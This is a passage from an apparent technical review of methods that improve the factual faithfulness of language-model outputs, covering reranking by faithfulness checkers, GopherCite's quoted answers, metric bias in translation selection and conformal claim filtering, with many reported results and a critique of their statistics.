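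A judge that compares candidates directly may catch errors that it would miss when scoring them one at a time, though at the higher cost described above. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an article reported that welfare recipients provided half of a rental company's income, but a summary left out the words "half of". ChatGPT accepted this summary when it appeared alone, but rejected it when the prompt also contained a correct version. The researchers saw the same pattern in some other cases.

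### Ranking and lookahead

Wan and colleagues tested their combined score and their lookahead method on summaries from BART, a model with about 400 million parameters. They used the CNN/DailyMail and XSum datasets. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and it is harder because its summaries copy less from the article.

For each dataset, 200 summaries per method were each judged by three annotators, and the majority decided the rating. A major error was one that would require a newspaper to print a correction, such as naming the wrong city. A minor error was one that most readers would overlook. To qualify, annotators had to explain the errors in three flawed summaries.

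The table gives the results for XSum. All automatic scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better except for DAE, which counts errors.

| Method | FactCC | DAE | QuestEval | BS-Fact | No errors, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 89.45 | 43.5% |
| Ranking by FactCC alone | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 | 89.44 | – |
| Ranking by the combined score | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 | 89.79 | 49.5% |
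| Beam search with lookahead | 23.38 | 50.04 | 39.24 | 90.78 | 56.5% |

Ranking by FactCC alone nearly doubled the FactCC score and changed none of the other three scores by more than 0.04. If the selected summaries were much more faithful, at least one of the other scores should have improved more. The ranking probably mostly selected summaries that FactCC overrates, though FactCC might instead detect errors that the other three miss. People did not rate these summaries, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Other checkers did better on this test. For example, ranking by BS-Fact alone lowered the DAE error rate from 63.49 to 56.33.

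Ranking by the combined score raised FactCC by 17 points, almost as much as ranking by FactCC alone. Human judges found a much smaller improvement than the FactCC gain suggested. The share of error-free summaries rose by six points, and the share with major errors fell from 44.5% to 36.5%.

Even the six points are uncertain. They correspond to 12 summaries out of 200. The standard error of a share p measured on n summaries is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.5 points here. For the difference between two such shares it is about 5 points:

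√(0.435 × 0.565 / 200 + 0.495 × 0.505 / 200) ≈ 0.050

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10 points, so the true gain from ranking could be zero. This calculation treats the two sets of summaries as independent, although they cover the same articles. The uncertainty is smaller if most articles got the same verdict under both methods. The gain would be significant at the 5% level if the verdict changed for fewer than about 38 of the 200 articles, but Wan and colleagues published only the totals, not how many verdicts changed.

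Lookahead's 13-point gain over beam search is outside the margin, but its seven-point lead over ranking is not. In principle, lookahead has an advantage over ranking because it is not limited to ten finished summaries. Some of its gain over beam search came from copying the article. Lookahead scored 7% lower than beam search on a measure of how freely summaries rephrase the article, while its share of error-free summaries was 30% higher in relative terms.

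On CNN/DailyMail, 98.0% of the beam search summaries were already free of errors. Both ranking and lookahead reached 98.5%, a difference of one summary. Ranking raised the FactCC score from 84.23 to 90.27. With so few errors left to fix, most of that six-point rise cannot reflect an improvement in factual accuracy as people judged it.

Human judgements and automatic scores also differed on which method was better. On XSum, the average of the four automatic scores, with the DAE scale reversed, is 46.5 for beam search, 50.8 for lookahead and 54.6 for ranking, but people placed lookahead above ranking. The difference is due to FactCC, whose score barely improved with lookahead. Without FactCC, the averages are 60.0 for lookahead and 59.5 for ranking. Lookahead optimised only BS-Fact, and Wan and colleagues explain that ranking comes first on the full average because it optimises the checkers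 that make up that average.

The researchers also asked whether the summaries were informative. Annotators saw summaries from five methods side by side and picked the ones that covered the article's main points best and worst. A method's rating is the percentage of times it was picked as best minus the percentage of times it was picked as worst.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.0 | −8.2 |
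| Random sampling | −20.5 | −23.8 |
| Beam search | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Ranking by the combined score | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 17.7 | 31.0 |

On CNN/DailyMail, ranking produced one more error-free summary but scored 11 points lower on informativeness. The gain is too small to justify the loss, if the loss is real. Annotators agreed much less about informativeness than about errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22 for informativeness and 0.63 for errors. The standard error of a difference between two ratings is roughly 4 to 7 points, depending on how independent the three annotators' choices are, so the loss is plausible but not certain. Lookahead's high ratings are more reliable, and they show that a method can improve faithfulness without making summaries less informative.

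### Quoted answers and a reward model

The largest gain comes from GopherCite, a question-answering system built at Google's DeepMind laboratory (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). It uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Every answer comes with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, so that a reader can check the support without reading the whole page.

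The system sends the question to Google Search and generates up to 64 answers, each based on one of the pages found. A reward model with seven billion parameters scores the answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model takes as input the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. It was trained on about 33,000 pairs of answers in which paid contractors had marked the one they preferred. The contractors' judgements had closely matched the researchers' own in a trial.

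The contractors also judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation was enough to convince the reader that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned to predict both judgments as well.

Menick and colleagues evaluated the system on 115 short factual questions and 121 requests for longer explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They also tested a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high reward scores. The table shows how often people judged the returned answer both plausible and supported.

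| Answer returned | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Highest-scoring of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Highest-scoring, after reinforcement learning | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

On factual questions, selection raised the number of good answers from 58 to 92 out of 115, or from 50.4% to 80%. The researchers' 90% margins of error are 7.7 percentage points for the first answer and 6.1 for the selected one, so the gain is too large to be due to chance. Human-written reference answers, shown with a supporting Wikipedia paragraph, scored 83.5%.

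Several differences from Falke's experiment could explain why selection worked so much better here. The reward model was trained on judgements of this system's own answers, while Falke's entailment models were trained on unrelated text. The reward model was also far larger, and the candidates varied more because they drew on different web pages. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. The people who rated the results used the same definitions of "plausible" and "supported" that had shaped the reward model's training, so their ratings measure the quality it was trained to select for, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

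The headline figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported results for the numbers of candidates that had worked best in their tests, 64 for factual questions and 16 for explanations. For explanations from the generator trained with reinforcement learning, the share of plausible answers fell as the number of candidates grew. On factual questions, reinforcement learning improved the first answer but worsened the results of selecting among candidates, possibly because it made them more alike.

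People also compared the system's answers directly with human ones. On factual questions, they preferred the selected answers to the reference answers 49.5% of the time. They preferred the best version's answers to highly rated Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. Menick and colleagues note that these preferences often reflected an answer's structure more than its content, which is a reason for caution about training a reward model on preferences alone.

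#### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also decline a question, replying "I don't know" when its best candidate's reward score is below a chosen threshold. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for explanations. Thresholds based on the generator's likelihood worked less well.

This is harder than reranking, because a single threshold requires scores that are roughly comparable across questions. The 90% figure is higher than the 83.5% for human reference answers, but the human answers covered every question, including the hard ones that GopherCite could skip.

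#### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues stress that a supported answer may still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, choosing the best of 16 answers for each question. People judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they judged the same answers without the quotations, using the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, only 22.2% were both true and informative.

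Gopher without search or quotations scored 21.2% on that combined measure. It gave true answers more often than GopherCite, 31.0% of the time compared with 22.4%, but they were less often informative. A vague or evasive reply can count as true, and GopherCite almost always gave a definite answer.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It was also asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and answered that they burn them, quoting a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotations are genuine and loosely support the answers.

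Menick and colleagues trace part of the problem to the format of supporting answers with quotes. Hardly anyone writes a web page to explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote for the true answer but can quote the slogan for a false one. Selecting for support can then favour the false answer, even if the reward model predicts people's judgements of support perfectly. The same process can work well when a page debunks the myth. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it found an article refuting the claim that they use only 10%.

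The researchers list other ways support can mislead. A web page may be wrong, a quotation may be cherry-picked from conflicting evidence, and some true statements need more than one quotation. For example, no United States president has been an AI researcher, but proving this would require a quotation about every president.

### Few recent studies with human ratings

Very few studies published in 2025 or 2026 have had people judge the outputs that a faithfulness score selected. One exception is a test of ConSUM, a method for news summaries from *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026). ConSUM gives each of 16 candidate summaries a total score. Agreement with 64 other summaries sampled from the same model counts for 75% of the total. The other 25% comes from a checker, either FENICE or FIZZ, which splits the candidate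 into atomic claims and compares them with the article.

The researchers had people rate summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 5, with three annotators per article.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| BART without reranking | 4.79 | 4.19 |
| Agreement only | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| Agreement and FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| Agreement and FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 |
| Written by people | 4.57 | 3.32 |

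The factuality ratings do not support Soetedjo and colleagues' conclusion that annotators consistently preferred their method. One version scored 0.08 points above ordinary BART and the other two scored slightly below it. The comparison used only 50 articles, and there was little room for improvement. Their figure for agreement among annotators, a rank correlation of 0.70, is also too high. For each article they took the highest of the three correlations between pairs of annotators, which would give a positive average even for random rankings.

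The generator in this human evaluation was BART, the same kind of model Wan and colleagues had used three years earlier. Soetedjo and colleagues also applied ConSUM to summaries from the newer Llama 3 and tested selection by FENICE or FIZZ alone, but they evaluated the results of both experiments only with automatic metrics.

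## Reranking experiments judged by automatic metrics

Researchers usually evaluate reranking with automatic metrics, which can compare thousands of texts with little effort. Some studies use the same checker that selected the outputs, while others use a similar model or a metric that works on a different principle. The more closely the metric resembles the checker, the weaker a higher score is as evidence that reranking made the outputs more faithful.

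### One model as selector and judge

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for answers that cite their sources. A language model receives a question and several 100-word passages, and writes an answer with citations. TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, then checks the citations. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages together entail them. Citation precision also penalises citations that add no support.

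To test reranking, the researchers sampled four answers per question from ChatGPT and returned the one with the highest citation recall. Citation recall was computed with TRUE, so TRUE was used both to select the answers and to evaluate them. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 73.6 → 84.8 | 72.5 → 81.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
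| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | 51.1 → 69.3 | 50.0 → 67.8 | 12.0 → 11.4 |
| QAMPARI (questions with lists as answers) | 20.5 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 21.4 | 20.8 → 22.8 |

Reranking greatly improved citations on two of the datasets but barely changed correctness. The correctness scores in the table measure how much of the expected content an answer contains, so adding a false statement does not lower them. They show that reranking removed little of the expected content, but not whether it removed errors.

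Gao and colleagues also had people check the citations in a sample of the answers, so we can see how much of the gain was real.

| Citation recall | According to TRUE | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 75.3 → 83.9 | 74.7 → 79.3 |
| ELI5 | 52.8 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 59.7 |

Human judges confirmed 4.6 of the 8.6 points that reranking added to TRUE's score on ASQA, and 8.9 of the 10.2 points it added on ELI5. Without reranking, TRUE's scores were within two points of the human scores for both ChatGPT and a weaker model. After reranking, they were 4.6 points too high on ASQA and 3.3 points too high on ELI5. A checker's scores can therefore be close to human scores on ordinary outputs and still be too high on the outputs it was used to select.

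### A similar model as judge

Harary and colleagues tested their one-billion-parameter checker, which penalises unsupported tokens during generation instead of reranking finished texts. They evaluated the summaries with two judges that had no part in the selection. MiniCheck, an entailment model with seven billion parameters, measured the share of summary sentences that the article supports, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the faithfulness of each summary. The table shows the checker's effect on two of Meta's Llama 3 models. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary.

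| Dataset and generator | MiniCheck | GPT-4.1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, 3 billion parameters | 76.2 → 82.4 | 3.34 → 3.59 | 14.3 → 14.1 |
| XSum, 8 billion parameters | 81.5 → 87.0 | 3.63 → 3.84 | 14.9 → 14.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 3 billion parameters | 80.1 → 85.8 | 3.68 → 3.73 | 18.9 → 19.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 8 billion parameters | 87.9 → 90.8 | 3.87 → 3.90 | 19.0 → 18.9 |

MiniCheck's scores rose by 2.9 to 6.2 points. GPT-4.1's ratings also improved clearly on XSum, but rose by only 0.05 and 0.03 on CNN/DailyMail. Each of the CNN/DailyMail ratings has a standard error of 0.02 or 0.03, so these increases could be due to chance.

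The two judges use different scales, but their results can be compared as shares of the gap between the two generators. On CNN/DailyMail, selecting with the checker closed about three quarters of the gap between the smaller and the larger model when measured by MiniCheck, and about a quarter when measured by GPT-4.1. On XSum, it closed the whole gap when measured by MiniCheck and 86% of it when measured by GPT-4.1. MiniCheck is more closely related to the selecting checker, and the gain was larger under MiniCheck on both datasets. Shared errors would produce this pattern, though MiniCheck may also be more sensitive to real improvements. GPT-4.1 is not fully independent either, since the researchers had used GPT-4 to mark errors and write flawed summaries for the checker's training data.

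For the smallest generator, which had one billion parameters, the new method scored highest with both judges. On XSum, the MiniCheck score was 66.7 without any intervention, 70.9 with lookahead and 74.8 with the new method. Context-aware decoding, which favours tokens that become more probable when the model is given the article, scored 70.1 without using a checker.

The changes in ROUGE-L were small. The largest drop was 0.8 points, for the smallest generator on XSum, where the reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. A more faithful summary will overlap less with such a reference. On CNN/DailyMail the same generator gained 0.9 points.

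### Judges that work differently

Wu and colleagues tested plain reranking as a baseline for their own search method. They sampled six answers and returned the one with the highest average score from SynCheck, their faithfulness checker. A separate system split the answer into atomic claims and compared each with the retrieved documents. Averaged over six tasks, reranking did no better than greedy decoding. With Llama 2 7B, 60.4% of claims were supported under reranking and 60.7% under greedy decoding. With Mistral 7B, the shares were 59.9% and 61.9%.

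With both models, reranking improved results on question answering, summarising and describing businesses from structured data, but worsened them on all three sets of biographies. For Llama 2, the share of supported claims rose from 62.8% to 74.5% in question answering but fell from 76.6% to 62.1% in biographies of famous people.

A weak checker does not obviously explain that loss. SynCheck scored 0.92 at telling faithful from unfaithful sentences in these biographies (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.79 in summaries, where reranking helped. However, the labels used to score it came from an entailment model for the biographies and from people for the summaries.

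The loss may instead come from the candidates, because random sampling can produce worse texts than greedy decoding. Even the best of six samples may then be worse than the greedy output. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier findings that beam search yields higher factuality scores than other decoding methods, especially random sampling. Comparing the selected output with one randomly chosen sample would separate the effect of selection from the quality of the candidates, but Wu and colleagues did not report this comparison.

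One experiment compared ways of choosing among Llama 2 samples on four tasks. When samples were chosen by likelihood, 60.0% of their claims were supported. This rose to 61.9% with SynCheck's entailment-like component alone and 63.5% with the full SynCheck score.

SynCheck with search did better than reranking, reaching 69.7% with Llama 2 and 66.8% with Mistral. But ending the answer before the first low-scoring sentence gave 68.0% and 68.8%, so much of the improvement may come from shorter answers. The search also beat greedy decoding when Wu and colleagues compared only the first few sentences of each answer, using the same number for both methods, so length does not explain all of the improvement.

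They also varied the number of sentences sampled at each step of the search. As the number grew, answers became more informative, but faithfulness fell before it rose. They recommend modest settings. Plain reranking may behave differently from this sentence-by-sentence search.

#### Agreement among samples

Sample & Select chooses sentences by the words they share with other samples, so any checker that compares a summary with its source is independent of the selection method. Malon and Zhu used SummaC, which checks for entailment, and QAFactEval, which compares answers drawn from the summary and the article. Three crowdworkers also judged each sentence in summaries of 50 articles. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B.

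| Dataset and method | SummaC | QAFactEval | Sentences without errors, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, beam search | 0.474 | 0.637 | 69.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail, Sample & Select | 0.619 | 0.642 | 74.7% |
| XSum, beam search | 0.386 | 0.616 | 73.9% |
| XSum, Sample & Select | 0.522 | 0.600 | 74.1% |

SummaC's score rose by about 0.14 on both datasets. Annotators found a moderate improvement on CNN/DailyMail and almost none on XSum, and QAFactEval hardly changed on either. But the share of sentences annotators marked as unsupported fell on both, from 8.5% to 4.6% on CNN/DailyMail and from 7.7% to 6.1% on XSum. Many of the other errors were harmless, such as an opening "Sure!", which annotators had to mark as a meaningless sentence.

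SummaC also ranked two methods in the wrong order on XSum, even though it was not used to select the outputs. It scored beam search at 0.386 and a variant that uses a different agreement score, SelfCheckGPT, to select sentences at 0.425. But people found only 63.8% of that variant's sentences free of errors, ten percentage points fewer than for beam search.

Malon and Zhu also tested certainty-based response ranking. On CNN/DailyMail with Llama 2, ranking by average log-probability scored 0.464 on SummaC and ranking by entailment-based agreement scored 0.453, compared with 0.448 for an ordinary sample. On each dataset, beam search beat both rankings on SummaC and QAFactEval with each of two generators. Human evaluation covered only the four methods with the highest SummaC scores, which excluded these rankings.

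### What selection revealed about a translation metric

Machine translation has the best measurements of this problem, because the field has many competing metrics and regular human evaluations. Researchers often select translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a translation metric to measure how similar each sample is to the others.

COMET is a neural network trained to predict people's ratings of translations. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it to choose among 100 sampled translations of each sentence, working between German and English. In one German sentence, a musician left a band in 1970, but the selected translation gave the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the samples had the right number or name.

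The researchers then counted wrong numbers. Selection by BLEU or chrF++, which measure overlapping words and characters, led to errors in 4.4% and 4.6% of the numbers. Selection by the 2020 version of COMET led to errors in 7.2%, and by the 2021 version, trained on more detailed error annotations, in 16.6%. Names were also less accurate with the 2020 version than with beam search. On a scale where 100 means all names match the reference, its translations into German scored 54.2, compared with 70.0 for beam search.

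A simpler test had largely failed to reveal COMET's weakness with numbers. It paired a correct translation with a copy containing swapped numbers, and COMET usually scored the correct one higher. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and COMET gave too little weight to a wrong number compared with other flaws. Such errors are also rarer in beam search output, so they do less damage when people use COMET only for evaluation.

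Amrhein and Sennrich retrained the 2020 version on artificial examples of these errors, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. For translations into German, the score for matching numbers rose from 89.1 to 90.2, still well below the 95.7 of beam search, and the score for names rose from 54.2 to 60.5.

### Related metrics rise together

When Wan, Liu and colleagues ranked summaries by FactCC, scores from the other checkers barely changed, a clear sign that the ranking might be optimising the checker. This sign may be absent when the other metrics are similar to the one used for selection. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) selected from 20 Chinese translations of each English text and scored the results with several metrics. Higher scores are better on every metric except MetricX.

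| Selection | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Selecting translations by COMET improved scores on COMET and two other neural metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, but lowered chrF by 3.5 points. chrF can fall even when quality does not, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. But Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. In a 2024 competition, a system that used COMET to select its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

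Language models prompted or trained as judges had the same problem. Using a judge called Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations raised the judge's own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had human raters evaluate translations selected by automatic metrics. They drew 128 translations per text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the raters marked errors in the selected translations for 400 texts in each of six language pairs. Selection by a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse.

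One metric used for selection was MetricX-QE, which scores a translation without a reference. People judged the selected translations to be worse than greedy ones, but six other neural metrics scored the selected translations higher. A researcher who followed the usual advice to evaluate with a different metric could easily have reported an improvement.

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the metrics give fluency too much weight. In one example, a seller writes in Chinese that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and another neural metric both selected a fluent translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection now improves fluency less, because modern models already write fluently, but still harms accuracy. Only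 one person rated each translation, so the individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### What agreement between two metrics shows

Neural translation metrics are often trained on similar human ratings and use similar network designs, so they can share errors. A metric's score can be split into three parts: real quality, an error it shares with related metrics, and an error of its own. Suppose these parts are independent, normally distributed and account for 50%, 25% and 25% of the variance. If selecting outputs by metric A raises their score on A by one point, real quality rises by 0.5 points on average, the shared error by 0.25 and A's own error by 0.25.

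A related metric B includes both the quality and the shared error, so its score rises by 0.75. That rise shows that A's own error did not produce the whole gain, but it does not show how much of the 0.75 is quality. B would rise by the same amount if quality accounted for 25% of the variance and the shared error for 50%.

Faithfulness checkers can also make the same errors as each other. All five of Falke's entailment models accepted the false sentence about a house "built for inspection", so selecting outputs with one model and judging them with another would not have exposed that mistake.

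### Selecting with several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues had the most success when they combined several metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 translations, and the program keeps the one with the best average rank. The best combination included neural metrics and simple measures of word and character overlap. People rated its choices significantly better than greedy translations overall, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. The researchers think it worked because different metrics give high scores to different bad translations. In the seller example, two other metrics gave the mistranslation low scores.

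Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the evaluation instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not select. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. They measured how well each metric's comparisons between systems matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match. Among high-quality systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. Across all systems, the two were practically equal, at 0.828.

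Switching to another single metric did not help in this test. Among the high-quality systems, xCOMET and MetricX both scored about 0.65, below COMET, even though COMET had selected the translations. Kovacs and colleagues advise human evaluation wherever feasible.

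## Experiments on keeping and deleting single claims

Reranking returns a complete candidate, including any errors in it. Claim filtering instead splits an output into atomic claims, scores each one, keeps those above a threshold and joins them into a new text. This can remove a false statement from a good answer and keep the rest.

Splitting text at sentence boundaries takes almost no compute, but it can leave several facts in one claim. A language model can write each fact as a statement that makes sense alone, but this takes much more compute. The claims' scores can come from a checker that reads a source or from agreement among samples. Raising the score threshold for keeping a claim removes more false claims but also more true ones. A language model usually joins the remaining claims, and it may add errors.

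### Merging claims from 50 answers

A program can also pool claims from several candidates. In the library example, candidate A mentioned the fire and candidate B gave the opening year. Reranking loses one of these facts, but a merged answer can include both.

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, built a program of this kind, called ASC. It samples 50 answers, splits them into sentences and groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters. It drops clusters with fewer sentences than a threshold, takes the longest sentence from each remaining cluster, and has the same language model merge these sentences into one answer. When the answer is a list, each item counts as a claim, and the program returns the items that enough samples share. The researchers tuned the threshold for lists on separate data. For longer answers,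 they set it so that the selected sentences would fit comfortably into the model's input.

They tested ASC with ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B on ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, the three datasets described above, and on QUEST, which asks for lists such as the novels of a given author. The table shows the ChatGPT results. All scores are percentages and come from comparisons with reference answers, so the evaluation did not use the agreement score that selected the claims.

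| Method | ASQA, expected answers found | ELI5, expected claims covered | QAMPARI, precision | QAMPARI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 37.1 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| One answer, filtered by agreement | 36.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| Most consistent whole answer | 39.1 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 19.2 |
| ASC | 44.1 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| ASC, using Wikipedia instead of agreement | 45.0 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

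ASC beat selecting a whole answer on every measure in the table. Filtering a single answer raised precision on QAMPARI but lowered recall, and slightly reduced F1, the harmonic mean of the two, from 15.4 to 15.0. Most of ASC's benefit therefore came from adding claims from other samples. On QUEST, ASC's F1 with ChatGPT was 9.8, compared with 8.2 for the most consistent whole answer, but the two methods were practically equal with Llama 2.

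As in the citation experiments above, false additions do not lower the ASQA and ELI5 scores, and ASC's answers to ASQA questions were nearly twice as long as ordinary ones. The longest of the 50 samples scored only 37.8 on ASQA, so length alone does not explain ASC's seven-point gain over an ordinary answer. Answers merged from the same number of randomly chosen clusters scored 42.6, so about four fifths of the gain required no judgement about which claims to trust. The agreement filter mattered much more on QAMPARI, where the model made many more mistakes. On that dataset, choosing clusters at random cut precision from 23.0 to 11.9.

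On ASQA, ASC scored almost as well as a perfect selector that always returned the best of the 50 complete answers. A perfect merger, which included every expected answer that appeared in any sample, would have scored 56.1. On QAMPARI, the perfect merger would have reached a recall of 40.1, almost twice that of ASC. Merging could therefore score much higher than reranking, though ASC is still far from that maximum.

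ASC's filter also misses some claims. The longest sentence in a cluster is the most likely to contain a detail that the other samples lack. The prompt for merging ASQA answers contained the instruction to "add any missing details", so the final text could include claims that appeared in none of the samples.

### A threshold with a guarantee

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) set the threshold to meet a chosen error rate using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates a score on labelled examples.

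People first label every claim in n answers, which form the calibration set. For each answer, the program finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest value from which upwards only correct claims remain. Suppose an answer about the library has these scores:

| Claim | Score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A local architect designed the library. | 0.9 | Yes |
| It closes on Mondays. | 0.8 | Yes |
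| It opened in 1952. | 0.6 | No |
| A fire damaged it in 1961. | 0.4 | Yes |

The threshold has to be just above 0.6 to remove the wrong year, so the answer also loses the fire, which is true.

The user then picks an acceptable error rate, α. The program sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 50 answers and α = 0.2, this is the 41st threshold. The program applies it to every new answer.

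The guarantee requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new answer's own safe threshold is then equally likely to take any of the 51 positions among the calibration values. The probability that it is no higher than the 41st calibration value is 41/51, or 80.4%, and in that case every remaining claim is correct. In general, if no two thresholds are equal:

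1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The probability applies to whole answers, so one wrong claim makes an answer a failure. It is also an average over possible calibration sets and prompts, and need not hold for each question. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average matched the target closely, but results varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

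An empty answer counts as correct, so even random scores satisfy the guarantee, and a poor scoring method only leads to more deletion. The proof also assumes that the language model joins the remaining claims into the final text without adding, dropping or changing any. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also requires the remaining claims to be coherent, since a correct step in a calculation may make no sense if the filter deleted an earlier one.

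#### Whose labels, and how much text

The researchers judged whether claims were correct themselves, because they had found extensive errors in labels from crowdworkers. They took GPT-4's answers to the first 50 prompts in each of three datasets, checked facts with Google, and labelled each claim factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. Only factual and subjective claims counted as correct, so a true statement that the researchers could not verify did not.

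The best practical score was the number of times a claim recurred in five further samples, with ties broken by GPT-4's stated confidence. On biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half the claims. A gain of about 15 points required deleting a quarter of the claims on questions from Google users and about a tenth on mathematics problems.

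These percentages do not measure whether filtering removes useful context. In one biography example, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people with that name and said that it needed more information. The filtered answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Its claims are correct, but a reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

### When the data change

A guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for one type of question. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a single threshold across eight categories of questions, with a target of 80% fully correct answers. With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the share ranged from 65% for questions about artworks to 88% for questions about films. GPT-4o supplied the correctness labels.

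The researchers then trained a small network to adjust the threshold to each prompt, which brought every category to between 78% and 81%. But the filter still removed about 81% of the correct claims, as it had with the single threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had kept around half of all claims at the same target, but it used a stronger generator and a different score. The newer study's score, which was based on the model's own token probabilities, was only moderately better than chance at finding false claims.

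Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the guarantee on answers that a model wrote with a reference text. They calibrated the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 claims and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was significant for mathematics. Filtering with some entailment-based scores met the target but kept few true claims, and the results changed when the researchers switched to other models.

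In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones. They used only false claims that a language model rated as something it might have written, which makes the test severe. The share of fully correct outputs dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left far more outputs empty.

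In this study, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat prompted language models as the scorer. The researchers estimate that it needed about one thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b, one of those language models, for the same amount of text.

Related methods have had similar problems. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies the technique to the opening steps of a model's reasoning. After calibration on arithmetic, the error rate on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, was 14.8% against a target of 5%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that, even with the same model and task, changing the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the model's weights after calibration made reliability estimates too optimistic.

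A possible remedy is to give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this improved coverage on multiple-choice questions from unfamiliar subjects. Choosing among fixed options is much simpler than filtering claims, so the method may not work as well for filtering.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

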